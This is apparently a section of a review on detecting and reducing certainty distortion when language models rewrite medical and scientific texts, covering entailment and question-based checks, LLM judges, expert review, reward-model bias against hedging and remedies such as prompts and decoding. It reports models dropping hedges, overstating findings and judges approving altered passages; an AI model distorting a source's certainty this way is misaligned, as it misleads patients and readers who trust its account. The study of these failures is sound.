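### Entailment in one or both directions

An entailment check uses a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Some versions, such as SummaC, split both texts into sentences, score the pairs and combine the results.

The source sentence allows that the drug may do nothing, but the rewrite, "The drug lowers the risk", rules that out. The rewrite therefore doesn't follow from the source, however many words they share. This is why a one-way entailment check can catch an error that barely affects similarity.

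A check of whether one text follows from the other can miss a change of meaning if it runs in only one direction. Suppose a source says that a drug may lower a risk, and the rewrite says that it does. Checking whether the source follows from the rewrite would miss this error, because if the drug lowers the risk, then it may lower the risk. Checking whether the rewrite follows from the source would catch it. If the source instead says that the drug lowers the risk and the rewrite says that it may, only the check from rewrite to source would catch the change. Running both checks catches overstatement and understatement, but it also rejects every rewrite that leaves something out.

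However, a model may not give the logically correct answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 language models on 14,320 yes-or-no questions about words such as "might", "probably" and "must". For example, "probably" implies "might", but not the reverse. Each model's score was its accuracy on the questions where the right answer was yes or on those where it was no, whichever was lower, so a model that always answered yes would score zero.

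Only nine models beat chance. Most favoured one answer regardless of the logic, and rewording a negative question without changing its meaning could change accuracy by up to 64 percentage points. Most of the models were openly available and general-purpose, so classifiers trained for entailment might do better. But a model that favours yes would be a poor choice for checking whether "lowers" follows from "may lower".

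### Questions and claims

A question-answering check picks out key phrases in the rewrite and generates questions that those phrases answer. Another model answers the questions from the source, and the program compares the two sets of answers. If a rewrite changes "The drug may lower the risk of stroke" to "The drug lowers the risk of stroke", the program might pick "stroke" and generate the question "What does the drug lower the risk of?" The answer from the source is also "stroke", so the rewrite passes. The question "Does the drug lower the risk of stroke?" would expose the change, because the answer from the source is "It may", but a program that builds questions around nouns probably won't generate it.

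Questions drawn from the rewrite also can't reveal omissions, so questions meant to find them have to come from the source, as in InfoLossQA. A question about the age range would show whether the rewrite had dropped it.

Claim checking splits a rewrite into short statements and looks for evidence for each. For example, "A trial of 1,000 adults shows that the drug lowers the risk of stroke in people aged 60 to 75" contains at least two claims, and the source might support the number of adults but not the effect of the drug. Unlike a single similarity score, this method shows the user which part is wrong.

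The splitting can cause errors if it separates a claim from its scope. The program might then accept a rewrite that applies the drug's effect to everyone and mentions the participants' ages elsewhere.

### False alarms after harmless edits

A check also has to avoid flagging rewrites that keep the meaning. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested this with summaries of science fiction stories, human rights judgments and computer science papers. GPT-4o edited the summaries in seven ways that should have kept them faithful, such as paraphrasing, simplifying and adding logically equivalent negations. A negation of this kind would change "Strokes were rarer on the drug" to "Strokes were not as common on the drug." The researchers then compared the scores from six automatic measures before and after the edits.

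The scores from all six measures changed to some extent. UniEval, which scores a text by answering questions about its quality, performed badly on the negations in all three subject areas. MiniCheck, which checks whether a source supports each sentence, was steadier but also had problems with negations, especially in legal texts.

The scores also depended on how much of the source the measure received. The researchers compared each summary sentence with the source sentences most similar to it and kept the best score. When they added two neighbouring sentences on each side of those source sentences, the average score from AlignScore, another of the measures, rose from 0.36 to 0.64 on the same legal summaries. A hospital or publisher therefore can't adopt a pass mark from another study without copying the rest of its setup.

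Keeping the best score can also hide overstatement. If a paper's title states a finding firmly but its discussion qualifies it with "may", a rewrite that leaves out "may" could match the title and pass.

Mujahid and colleagues used an entailment model, rather than people, to confirm that GPT-4o's edits preserved the meaning. That model is similar to some of the measures they were testing. Models often change how certain a claim sounds when they paraphrase it, so some of the lower scores may have been correct. The experiment tested only edits that should have preserved the meaning, so the measure whose scores changed least wasn't necessarily the best at finding real errors.

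### Why added explanations defeat a check against the source

Plain-language summaries explain terms that the source leaves unexplained. For *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025), annotators with biomedical degrees labeled 2,740 sentences from 200 published, human-written summaries, mostly of Cochrane reviews. They classed 44% of the sentences as explanations that added content to the abstract, and 66% of those had no supporting sentence in the abstract. A check against the abstract alone would therefore find no support for about 29% of all the sentences.

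*APPLS*, an earlier set of tests for measures of plain-language summaries, altered human-written summaries and checked whether the scores fell. One change was to replace the name of a disease with that of a related one. According to You and Guo, this work showed that common measures could be used to check content supported by the source, but not whether added information was right. Asking a language model for a score was promising, but was also not very sensitive to errors in the explanations.

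PlainQAFact tries to solve this by treating the two kinds of sentence differently:

1. A classifier labels each sentence as a simplification of the abstract or an added explanation.
2. For an explanation, the program retrieves passages from medical textbooks and a clinical reference collection. For a simplification, it uses only the abstract.
3. Llama 3.1 extracts key phrases from the sentence, and another model writes questions about them.
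4. A third model answers the questions from the abstract and any retrieved passages.
5. The program compares the answers using BERTScore and averages the results over all the sentences.

You and Guo measured how often the program scored a correct summary above an altered one; guessing would give 50%. For summaries made up only of explanations, the rate rose from 72.7% with the abstract alone to 81.0% with the outside passages.

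The improvement for whole summaries was smaller, from 94.3% to 96.4%. An existing question-answering measure did equally well, and GPT-4o reached 99.2%. But GPT-4o had also written the altered versions, which may have made them easier for it to detect. PlainQAFact also had the best results among the automatic measures, excluding language models used as judges, in a further test with swapped medical terms.

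PlainQAFact did much worse on summaries that language models had written, scoring 66.1% with an uncertainty range that included the score expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 75.7%, and QuestEval, an older question-answering measure, scored 86.4%. PlainQAFact's result was partly due to unreliable labels, according to You and Guo, and only 33 of the summaries in the test were classed as wrong. Still, this was the only one of the three collections that contained errors a model had made on its own, the kind a hospital would need to find.

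Sorting the sentences is also difficult. Agreement between annotators on whether a sentence was an explanation was only 0.43, where 1 is perfect, and 42% of the sentences they classed as explanations described methods or results. Cochrane summary writers have the whole review, so many of these details probably came from there. You can check what a duodenum is in a textbook, but not how many people in a particular trial had side effects. For sentences about methods or results, checking the full review would be more useful than searching for outside evidence.

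Even when PlainQAFact works as intended, its score combines faithfulness with factuality. A high score could mean that the abstract supports everything, or that the model added accurate information from elsewhere. Separate scores would help readers tell the difference.

### Testing a judge of certainty

Researchers can ask a language model directly about the kind of change they want to detect. Belem and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to judge certainty distortion, and checked it by comparing its answers on 240 pairs of texts with those of 129 people recruited online. Agreement among those people was only about 0.25.

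The researchers next compared each person's answers with the average of everyone else's. On a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is the same ranking, the typical person scored 0.34 and the judge scored 0.47. An older classifier trained to score certainty scored about 0.16 lower than the judge. It scored each text separately. In a related test, the older classifiers gave nearly all firm texts high scores, which left little room to detect a further increase. In one X-ray example, the source reports that the heart "appears" to be at the upper end of normal size, and the rewrite states that it is a normal size. The classifier found no change, but the judge found a clear increase in certainty.

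The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for one ordinary rater on this task, but that is a low standard when raters agree so little, and a score of 0.47 still allows many errors. A single judge may also repeat the same mistake across thousands of texts, whereas different people's mistakes tend to cancel out when their ratings are averaged.

The validation covers single sentences. Belem and colleagues tested their whole-document procedure on only 160 pairs in which they had deliberately preserved or changed the level of certainty, though the results generally went in the intended direction.

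### Hiding a changed word in a reworded passage

In November 2026, Kaliutau tested judges on the broader question of whether a rewrite preserves the meaning of its source. The test used 80 short passages, each with one planted change. In 40 passages, a modal word changed, such as "may" to "will". In 29, a frequency or quantity changed, such as "often" to "always", and in the other 11, a number became more precise.

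Each judge saw the altered passage in two forms. The bare version was identical to the source except for the planted change. For the reworded version, the model Gemma 4 31B rewrote the rest of the passage but kept the altered sentence word for word. Kaliutau then had the judges assess the reworded versions again with a strict checklist of the kinds of change to look for. The judges should have rejected every altered passage.

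| Judge | Bare change approved | Reworded passage approved | Reworded passage approved with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

The totals vary because some judgments were missing or unusable. Among passages with usable answers in both conditions, rewording raised false approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points, depending on the judge. The checklist then reduced them by 24 to 76 points. No judge approved a bare change but rejected the reworded version of the same passage.

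A planted change is easy to spot when it is the only difference, but a judge may treat it as less important when the surrounding text has changed too. For example, DeepSeek rejected a passage when the only change was from "often" to "always" in "We often mistake familiarity for understanding." When the surrounding text was also reworded, DeepSeek detected the change but described it as a "minor" shift that did not alter the overall meaning, and approved the passage. With the checklist, it rejected the reworded passage.

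This is a problem for judges tested only on isolated edits, because real rewrites usually change the surrounding text. But the audit is limited because one model produced all the rewrites, one annotator selected the planted changes, and 20 of the 24 rewrites reviewed had another possible change of meaning besides the planted one.

Those extra changes gave the judges more reasons to reject the reworded passages, which makes the rise in false approvals more striking. They also make the benefit of the checklist harder to interpret, because a judge could have rejected a passage for an extra change without noticing the planted one. In two of the 24 rewrites, the planted change was no longer clear in context. One passage changed a claim to "always" but gave an exception in the next sentence.

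The checklist may also reject too many good rewrites. Kaliutau's test couldn't measure this because it included no faithful paraphrases of whole passages. The closest thing was a copy of each source with only a heading added, and GLM rejected 8 of 77 of these when using the checklist. Only three of the eight comparisons met all the standards Kaliutau set in advance for missing answers and control passages, but the missing answers couldn't have changed the direction of any result.

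### Expert review

Researchers usually check automatic measures against human judgments, preferably from people who know the subject. An expert can recognise that "side effects" isn't the same as "adverse events", or that a missing exception changes who can claim on an insurance policy. Typically, two experts compare the texts independently and a third settles disagreements, as in You and Guo's study. Reviewers may also grade each error by severity, as translators do with MQM.

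Experts can also miss errors. A cardiologist who already believes that a type of drug prevents strokes might not notice that a rewrite has dropped the word "may", while a patient would believe the sentence as written. Kaliutau suggests showing reviewers the original phrase next to the edited sentence, which makes a changed word harder to overlook. Reviewers would still need the rest of the source to find omissions.

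### What low agreement means for any measure

Suppose that each rater's answer combines a perception shared by all raters with some random error, and that the answers of any two raters have a correlation of *r*. The reliability of an average of *n* raters is then

reliability = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If *r* is 0.25, the reliability is 0.25 for one rater, 0.5 for three and 0.8 for twelve. Even a measure that captured the shared perception perfectly would correlate at only 0.5 (√0.25) with a single rater, so a researcher who tested it against one person would probably think it mediocre. These numbers are only a rough guide, because Belem and colleagues' agreement figure isn't exactly a correlation between two raters, but they show why a small panel can't settle which of two good measures is better.

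Agreement also depends on which texts people compare. When three members of that team labelled 150 of the deliberately edited pairs, their agreement was about 0.74 for pairs with a planted change in certainty and 0.22 for pairs without one. People may therefore recognise clear changes fairly reliably but disagree about whether a small difference counts. Some of the gap could also come from how agreement is calculated, because measures that correct for chance can give low values when most answers are the same.

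Asking a narrower question can raise agreement between raters. But a measure that raters can apply consistently, such as Peters and Chin-Yee's coding of tense, may miss what matters most to readers.

When raters disagree, some answers can still be better than others. "Lowers" rules out the possibility of no effect, which "may lower" leaves open, even if half the raters see no difference in certainty. The raters' answers are better evidence of the likely harm than of whether the meaning changed. If most patients would understand the two sentences the same way, restoring "may" would correct the rewrite but do little to correct what they believe.

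## Why models change meaning and what reduces it

A model that drops "may" probably does so when it chooses its words, not when it interprets the source. Du and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash could usually classify the kinds of hedges that it often failed to keep when rewriting. Each document contained about eight hedged or negated terms on average, but having to handle several at once doesn't seem to explain the loss. The model classified them slightly more accurately when it saw five together (82%) than when it saw one at a time (78%), although those were short extracts, which are easier than a whole document.

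### Habits from human writing

Models learn from texts in which people have often already removed the hedges, and Du and colleagues suggest that this teaches models to remove them too. Belem and colleagues propose more specifically that a model learns the conventions of each kind of writing and applies them however certain the source is. Science journalists tend to write confidently, while radiologists have established ways of expressing degrees of doubt, so this explanation would fit the high distortion rates for news and the lower ones for X-ray reports.

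Imitating journalists can't be the whole explanation, because the journalists' own sentences changed certainty much less often than the models' rewrites did. Models also changed certainty in ordinary scientific paraphrases, although academic writers hedge by convention. Neither team compared models trained on different texts, which would test the explanation more directly.

### Training that rewards confident answers

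After learning from text, a chatbot usually goes through preference training. People or another model compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers the reward model scores highly. If the raters like decisive answers, the chatbot will learn to sound decisive. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the same process could also explain overgeneralisation, since a broad claim seems useful to more people.

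In an early study of models that answered questions, Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that the models began to favour emphatic wording only after preference training, and that reward models gave lower scores to expressions of doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that the reward models also scored plain statements above those with emphatic words such as "definitely".

More recent reward models have a similar bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on questions about mathematics and general knowledge, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. Given two wrong answers, all five tended to prefer the one without the hedge. When the hedge was on the correct answer, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

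But a biased reward model doesn't always produce a more confident chatbot. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with one of the same five reward models, and its stated confidence stayed where it had started. Confidence rose only when they added a penalty for long answers:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens ÷ 100)

Tokens are words or pieces of words, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With the penalty, the model gave shorter answers, as intended, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. The Llama model had already been trained as a chatbot, which could have raised its confidence before the experiment.

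The effect also depends on who or what rates the answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a model that answers questions about images used 2.3 times as many hedges, such as "appears to be" and "likely", after being trained using ratings from an LLM judge.

None of these experiments involved rewriting a source. A direct test would compare a model's rewrites of the same findings before and after preference training. Peters and Chin-Yee see some support for their explanation in ChatGPT-4.5, which overgeneralised less than ChatGPT-4o and was still a "research preview". This is weak evidence, because a preview model may have had as much preference training as a finished one.

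### Brevity and belief

Lamparth and colleagues' penalty shows that pressure to be brief can make a model sound surer. But shortening only partly explains why rewrites sound more certain. After Belem and colleagues adjusted for length and similarity to the source, news rewriting still raised certainty more often than paraphrasing did.

Models may also strengthen claims that their training has led them to treat as true. To test this, Belem and colleagues asked the models how far they supported or opposed each scientific claim, then compared the answers with the changes in certainty. The correlation was about −0.1, which is close to zero and negative, whereas this explanation predicts a positive correlation. Prior belief could still have some influence, because a model's answer about a claim may not reflect everything it has learned. But prior belief can't easily explain why models also raised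 the certainty of X-ray sentences about patients they had no other information about.

### Asking the model to keep the certainty

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their scientific prompts, one after another: "Preserve semantics of the original text", "Do not hallucinate" and "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three, average certainty distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewrites.

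The instructions about semantics and hallucination reduced overstatement and understatement by similar proportions, so models still overstated more often. Only the instruction about certainty brought the two roughly into balance. That is an improvement, but understating one finding doesn't help a patient who reads an overstated one. The team tested the certainty instruction only in combination with the other two, so it might work as well alone. Together, the three add just 18 words to a prompt. The larger drawback may be style, since a news story that keeps every "may" and "suggests" will probably sound less like news.

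Du and colleagues tried a similar "guarded" prompt for clinical documents. They told models to use only the source, add no diagnoses or interpretations, and keep hedged statements hedged.

| | Same level of certainty: basic prompt (%) | Guarded prompt (%) | Stated as definite: basic prompt (%) | Guarded prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, for clinicians | 43.3 | 62.5 | 41.9 | 24.6 |
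| Gemini 2.5 Flash, for clinicians | 45.6 | 62.5 | 38.1 | 23.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, for clinicians | 44.4 | 56.2 | 37.9 | 29.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, for patients | 33.6 | 43.4 | 45.0 | 40.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, for patients | 39.0 | 46.1 | 42.7 | 37.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, for patients | 37.8 | 47.7 | 42.8 | 34.4 |

The prompt raised preservation by 12 to 19 percentage points in summaries for clinicians but by only 7 to 10 points in versions for patients, who are less able to notice errors. Even the best result was below 63%. With the prompt, the models also kept more of the source's medical terms. Claude kept 68% of them in summaries for clinicians, up from 55%, so those summaries were probably longer or closer to the original wording. Closer wording may explain some of the gain in preservation, because the scoring method detects the source's own phrases most easily.

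A general instruction to be accurate can make models overgeneralise more. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised conclusion rose to 1.9 times those with the simple prompt (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). On medical abstracts, DeepSeek's overgeneralisation rate rose from 26% to 67% and ChatGPT-4o's from 45% to 60%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate was the exception, falling from 11% to 4%.

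Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant when they try not to, but they acknowledge that the comparison is speculative. A simpler possible explanation is that the request for accuracy didn't mention scope. Without an instruction to keep the age group or the past tense, a model may not treat "The drug lowers the risk" as inaccurate. However, "Do not hallucinate" is just as vague, and it didn't backfire when Belem and colleagues measured certainty.

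Peters and Chin-Yee also propose that developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense. This would almost certainly improve scores on their measure, which depends on tense, but laypeople take past-tense findings to apply almost as widely as generics. An instruction to state who took part, what they received and for how long would probably help readers more, though it would make the summary longer.

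### Why the studies disagree about temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. If a word's original probability is *p*, a temperature of *T* makes its new probability proportional to

p^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. As the temperature approaches 0, the model almost always picks the likeliest word.

Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend 0 for important work. But Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of 0 increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, and that most of the extra changes made claims firmer.

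Both results could be right, because one team measured scope, mainly through tense, and the other measured certainty. Suppose a model gives "lowers" a probability of 60% and "may lower" 40%. It keeps the hedge in 40% of rewrites at a temperature of 1, 31% at 0.5, and none at 0. If it also gives the past tense "lowered" 60% and the present tense "lowers" 40%, it always uses the past tense at a temperature of 0. A lower temperature makes the model choose its most likely wording more often, which could preserve the past tense and remove the hedge in the same summary.

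Other differences could also explain the conflict. Peters and Chin-Yee's models summarised whole abstracts, while those in the other study rewrote single sentences and, for paraphrases, had to avoid copying phrases. The teams also used different models and compared a temperature of 0 with different higher temperatures. Scoring the same rewrites for both tense and certainty would help settle the question. Until then, setting the temperature to 0 is a poor way to preserve hedges. Du and colleagues did so throughout, and their models still lost many hedges. A temperature of 0 also makes the wording less varied, and many chatbot websites don't let users change the temperature.

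### Checking and training

Belem and colleagues suggest having a model write several versions and a second model reject any that change how certain a claim sounds. If 40% of rewrites were faulty and the faults were independent, all three of three versions would be faulty about 6% of the time (0.4³). The real gain would be smaller, because some sentences are hard to rewrite correctly on every attempt and the checking model makes mistakes. A strict checklist, like the one Kaliutau gave to LLM judges, would catch more errors but might reject good rewrites. Three versions and three checks take several times as much computing as one rewrite. If every version failed, the system could keep the original sentence.

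*BLooP* (2026) intervenes earlier, while the model is choosing words. It favours pairs of neighbouring words that also occur in the source, so for the invented stroke trial it would make "may lower" more likely. Human raters judged BLooP summaries more faithful than ordinary ones in 18% of comparisons, less faithful in 8%, and equally faithful in the rest. They found no difference in readability. But the method might work less well for a patient, who needs a version without source phrases such as "risk ratio".

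Training can also target faithfulness directly. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) uses several automatic measures to choose the more faithful of two summaries, then trains the model to make that summary more likely than the other. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) trains models on artificial tasks and has an LLM judge rate their summaries and simplifications for readability and coherence. Those ratings could show whether the training has made the text harder to read, but a rewrite that drops "may" could still get full marks. In general, training will teach a model to keep hedges only if the measures it uses can detect a missing one. Training also requires many examples and access to the model's internal settings, which most hospitals and newsrooms don't have.

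Fein and colleagues tried to correct the reward model itself. They found a direction associated with hedging by taking the difference between the model's average internal activity for hedged answers and for direct answers. Removing that direction reduced the penalty for hedging in all five reward models without significantly lowering their accuracy on a standard test. A corrected model still scored direct answers higher when it had ranked the answers correctly, but now scored hedged answers higher when it had ranked them wrongly, as a well-calibrated reward model should. The correction requires little data, but a chatbot trained with the corrected reward model might still drop hedges from a source.

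A correction can also create a new problem, as the length penalty did when it made answers overconfident. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and concluded that none reported enough evidence to rule out such a side effect. For example, rewarding a model for keeping hedges might teach it to add "may" to well-supported claims. The training would have to penalise making claims either more or less certain.

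### What clinicians change in AI drafts

Some clinics use AI systems that listen to an appointment and draft the medical note, which the clinician edits before signing. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts with the final versions of 62,811 note sections from two such systems at University of California Health. They searched for 536 words and phrases that can express certainty or doubt.

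In the passages that clinicians reworded, the number of these terms rose from 6,990 to 10,381. Clinicians added them to 4,803 sections where the passages had none before, and removed them all from the passages in 3,135. Overall, the changes made 3,440 sections less certain and 2,516 more certain. The other nine-tenths of sections had no such edits or no overall shift. Clinicians most often replaced "likely" with "possibly", which they did 71 times.

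Much of the increase in these figures comes from longer text, so they may not show clinicians putting back doubt that the AI left out. The average amount of reworded text per section grew from 3.8 to 5.45 words, while the number of terms per 100 words barely changed, from about 2.9 before editing to 3.0 after. The list also includes "or" and "if", which often have nothing to do with doubt, and it has 386 terms for uncertainty but only 46 for certainty, so any added text is more likely to count as a move towards uncertainty.

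Clinicians' changes from "likely" to "possibly" are better evidence, because they don't depend on length. The reverse change wasn't among the ten most common substitutions, so clinicians made it at most 19 times. But they changed "likely" to "possibly" only 71 times in nearly 63,000 sections. Some clinicians may also hedge to protect themselves legally, so a more cautious note isn't always more accurate. The study had no independent check of what the evidence in each case supported.

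Clinicians also had an advantage that most reviewers lack, because they were at the appointment. Someone checking a rewritten research paper has to read the original. Clinicians still deleted an average of 3.4 sentences per section, reworded 0.8 and added 2.6. Many of those edits had nothing to do with certainty, but they suggest that careful human review can use up much of the time an AI draft saves.

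### Keeping the source in view

Readers can also compare the two texts themselves. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) describes several systems that help. Traceable Texts links phrases in an AI summary to the matching phrases in the source. InkSync highlights AI text that seems to contain new information and prompts the user to verify it. The paper argues that such tools should also show how a source supports a claim, not just whether it does.

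These tools suit different errors. InkSync's warning could catch "the drug's makers" in the version of the stroke trial for distrustful readers, since the source doesn't mention any makers. It would probably miss a deleted "may", because the deletion adds no obvious new information. A link to the source sentence would show the reader the original "may". Neither tool would reliably reveal an omitted confidence interval, because the rewrite has no phrase to highlight or link.

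A system can also leave the source intact and add explanations around it. In *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025), readers select a passage and ask a question, and the answer appears in the margin with an icon marking it as AI text. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) instead has readers mark the sentences they find difficult, so that simplification can focus on those. Sentences that the model doesn't rewrite keep their hedges. However, readers have to do more work, and the page stays longer or harder to read than a full rewrite.

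Checking a rewrite against its source is hardest for the people who most need the rewrite. A doctor can compare a summary with a linked abstract in a minute, but a patient who couldn't understand the abstract will gain little from seeing it again. For such patients, it may be better to show only the sentence that states the main conclusion. "The drug may lower the risk of stroke in this age group" is short enough to print under a simplified version, and most adults could see from it that the researchers were unsure.
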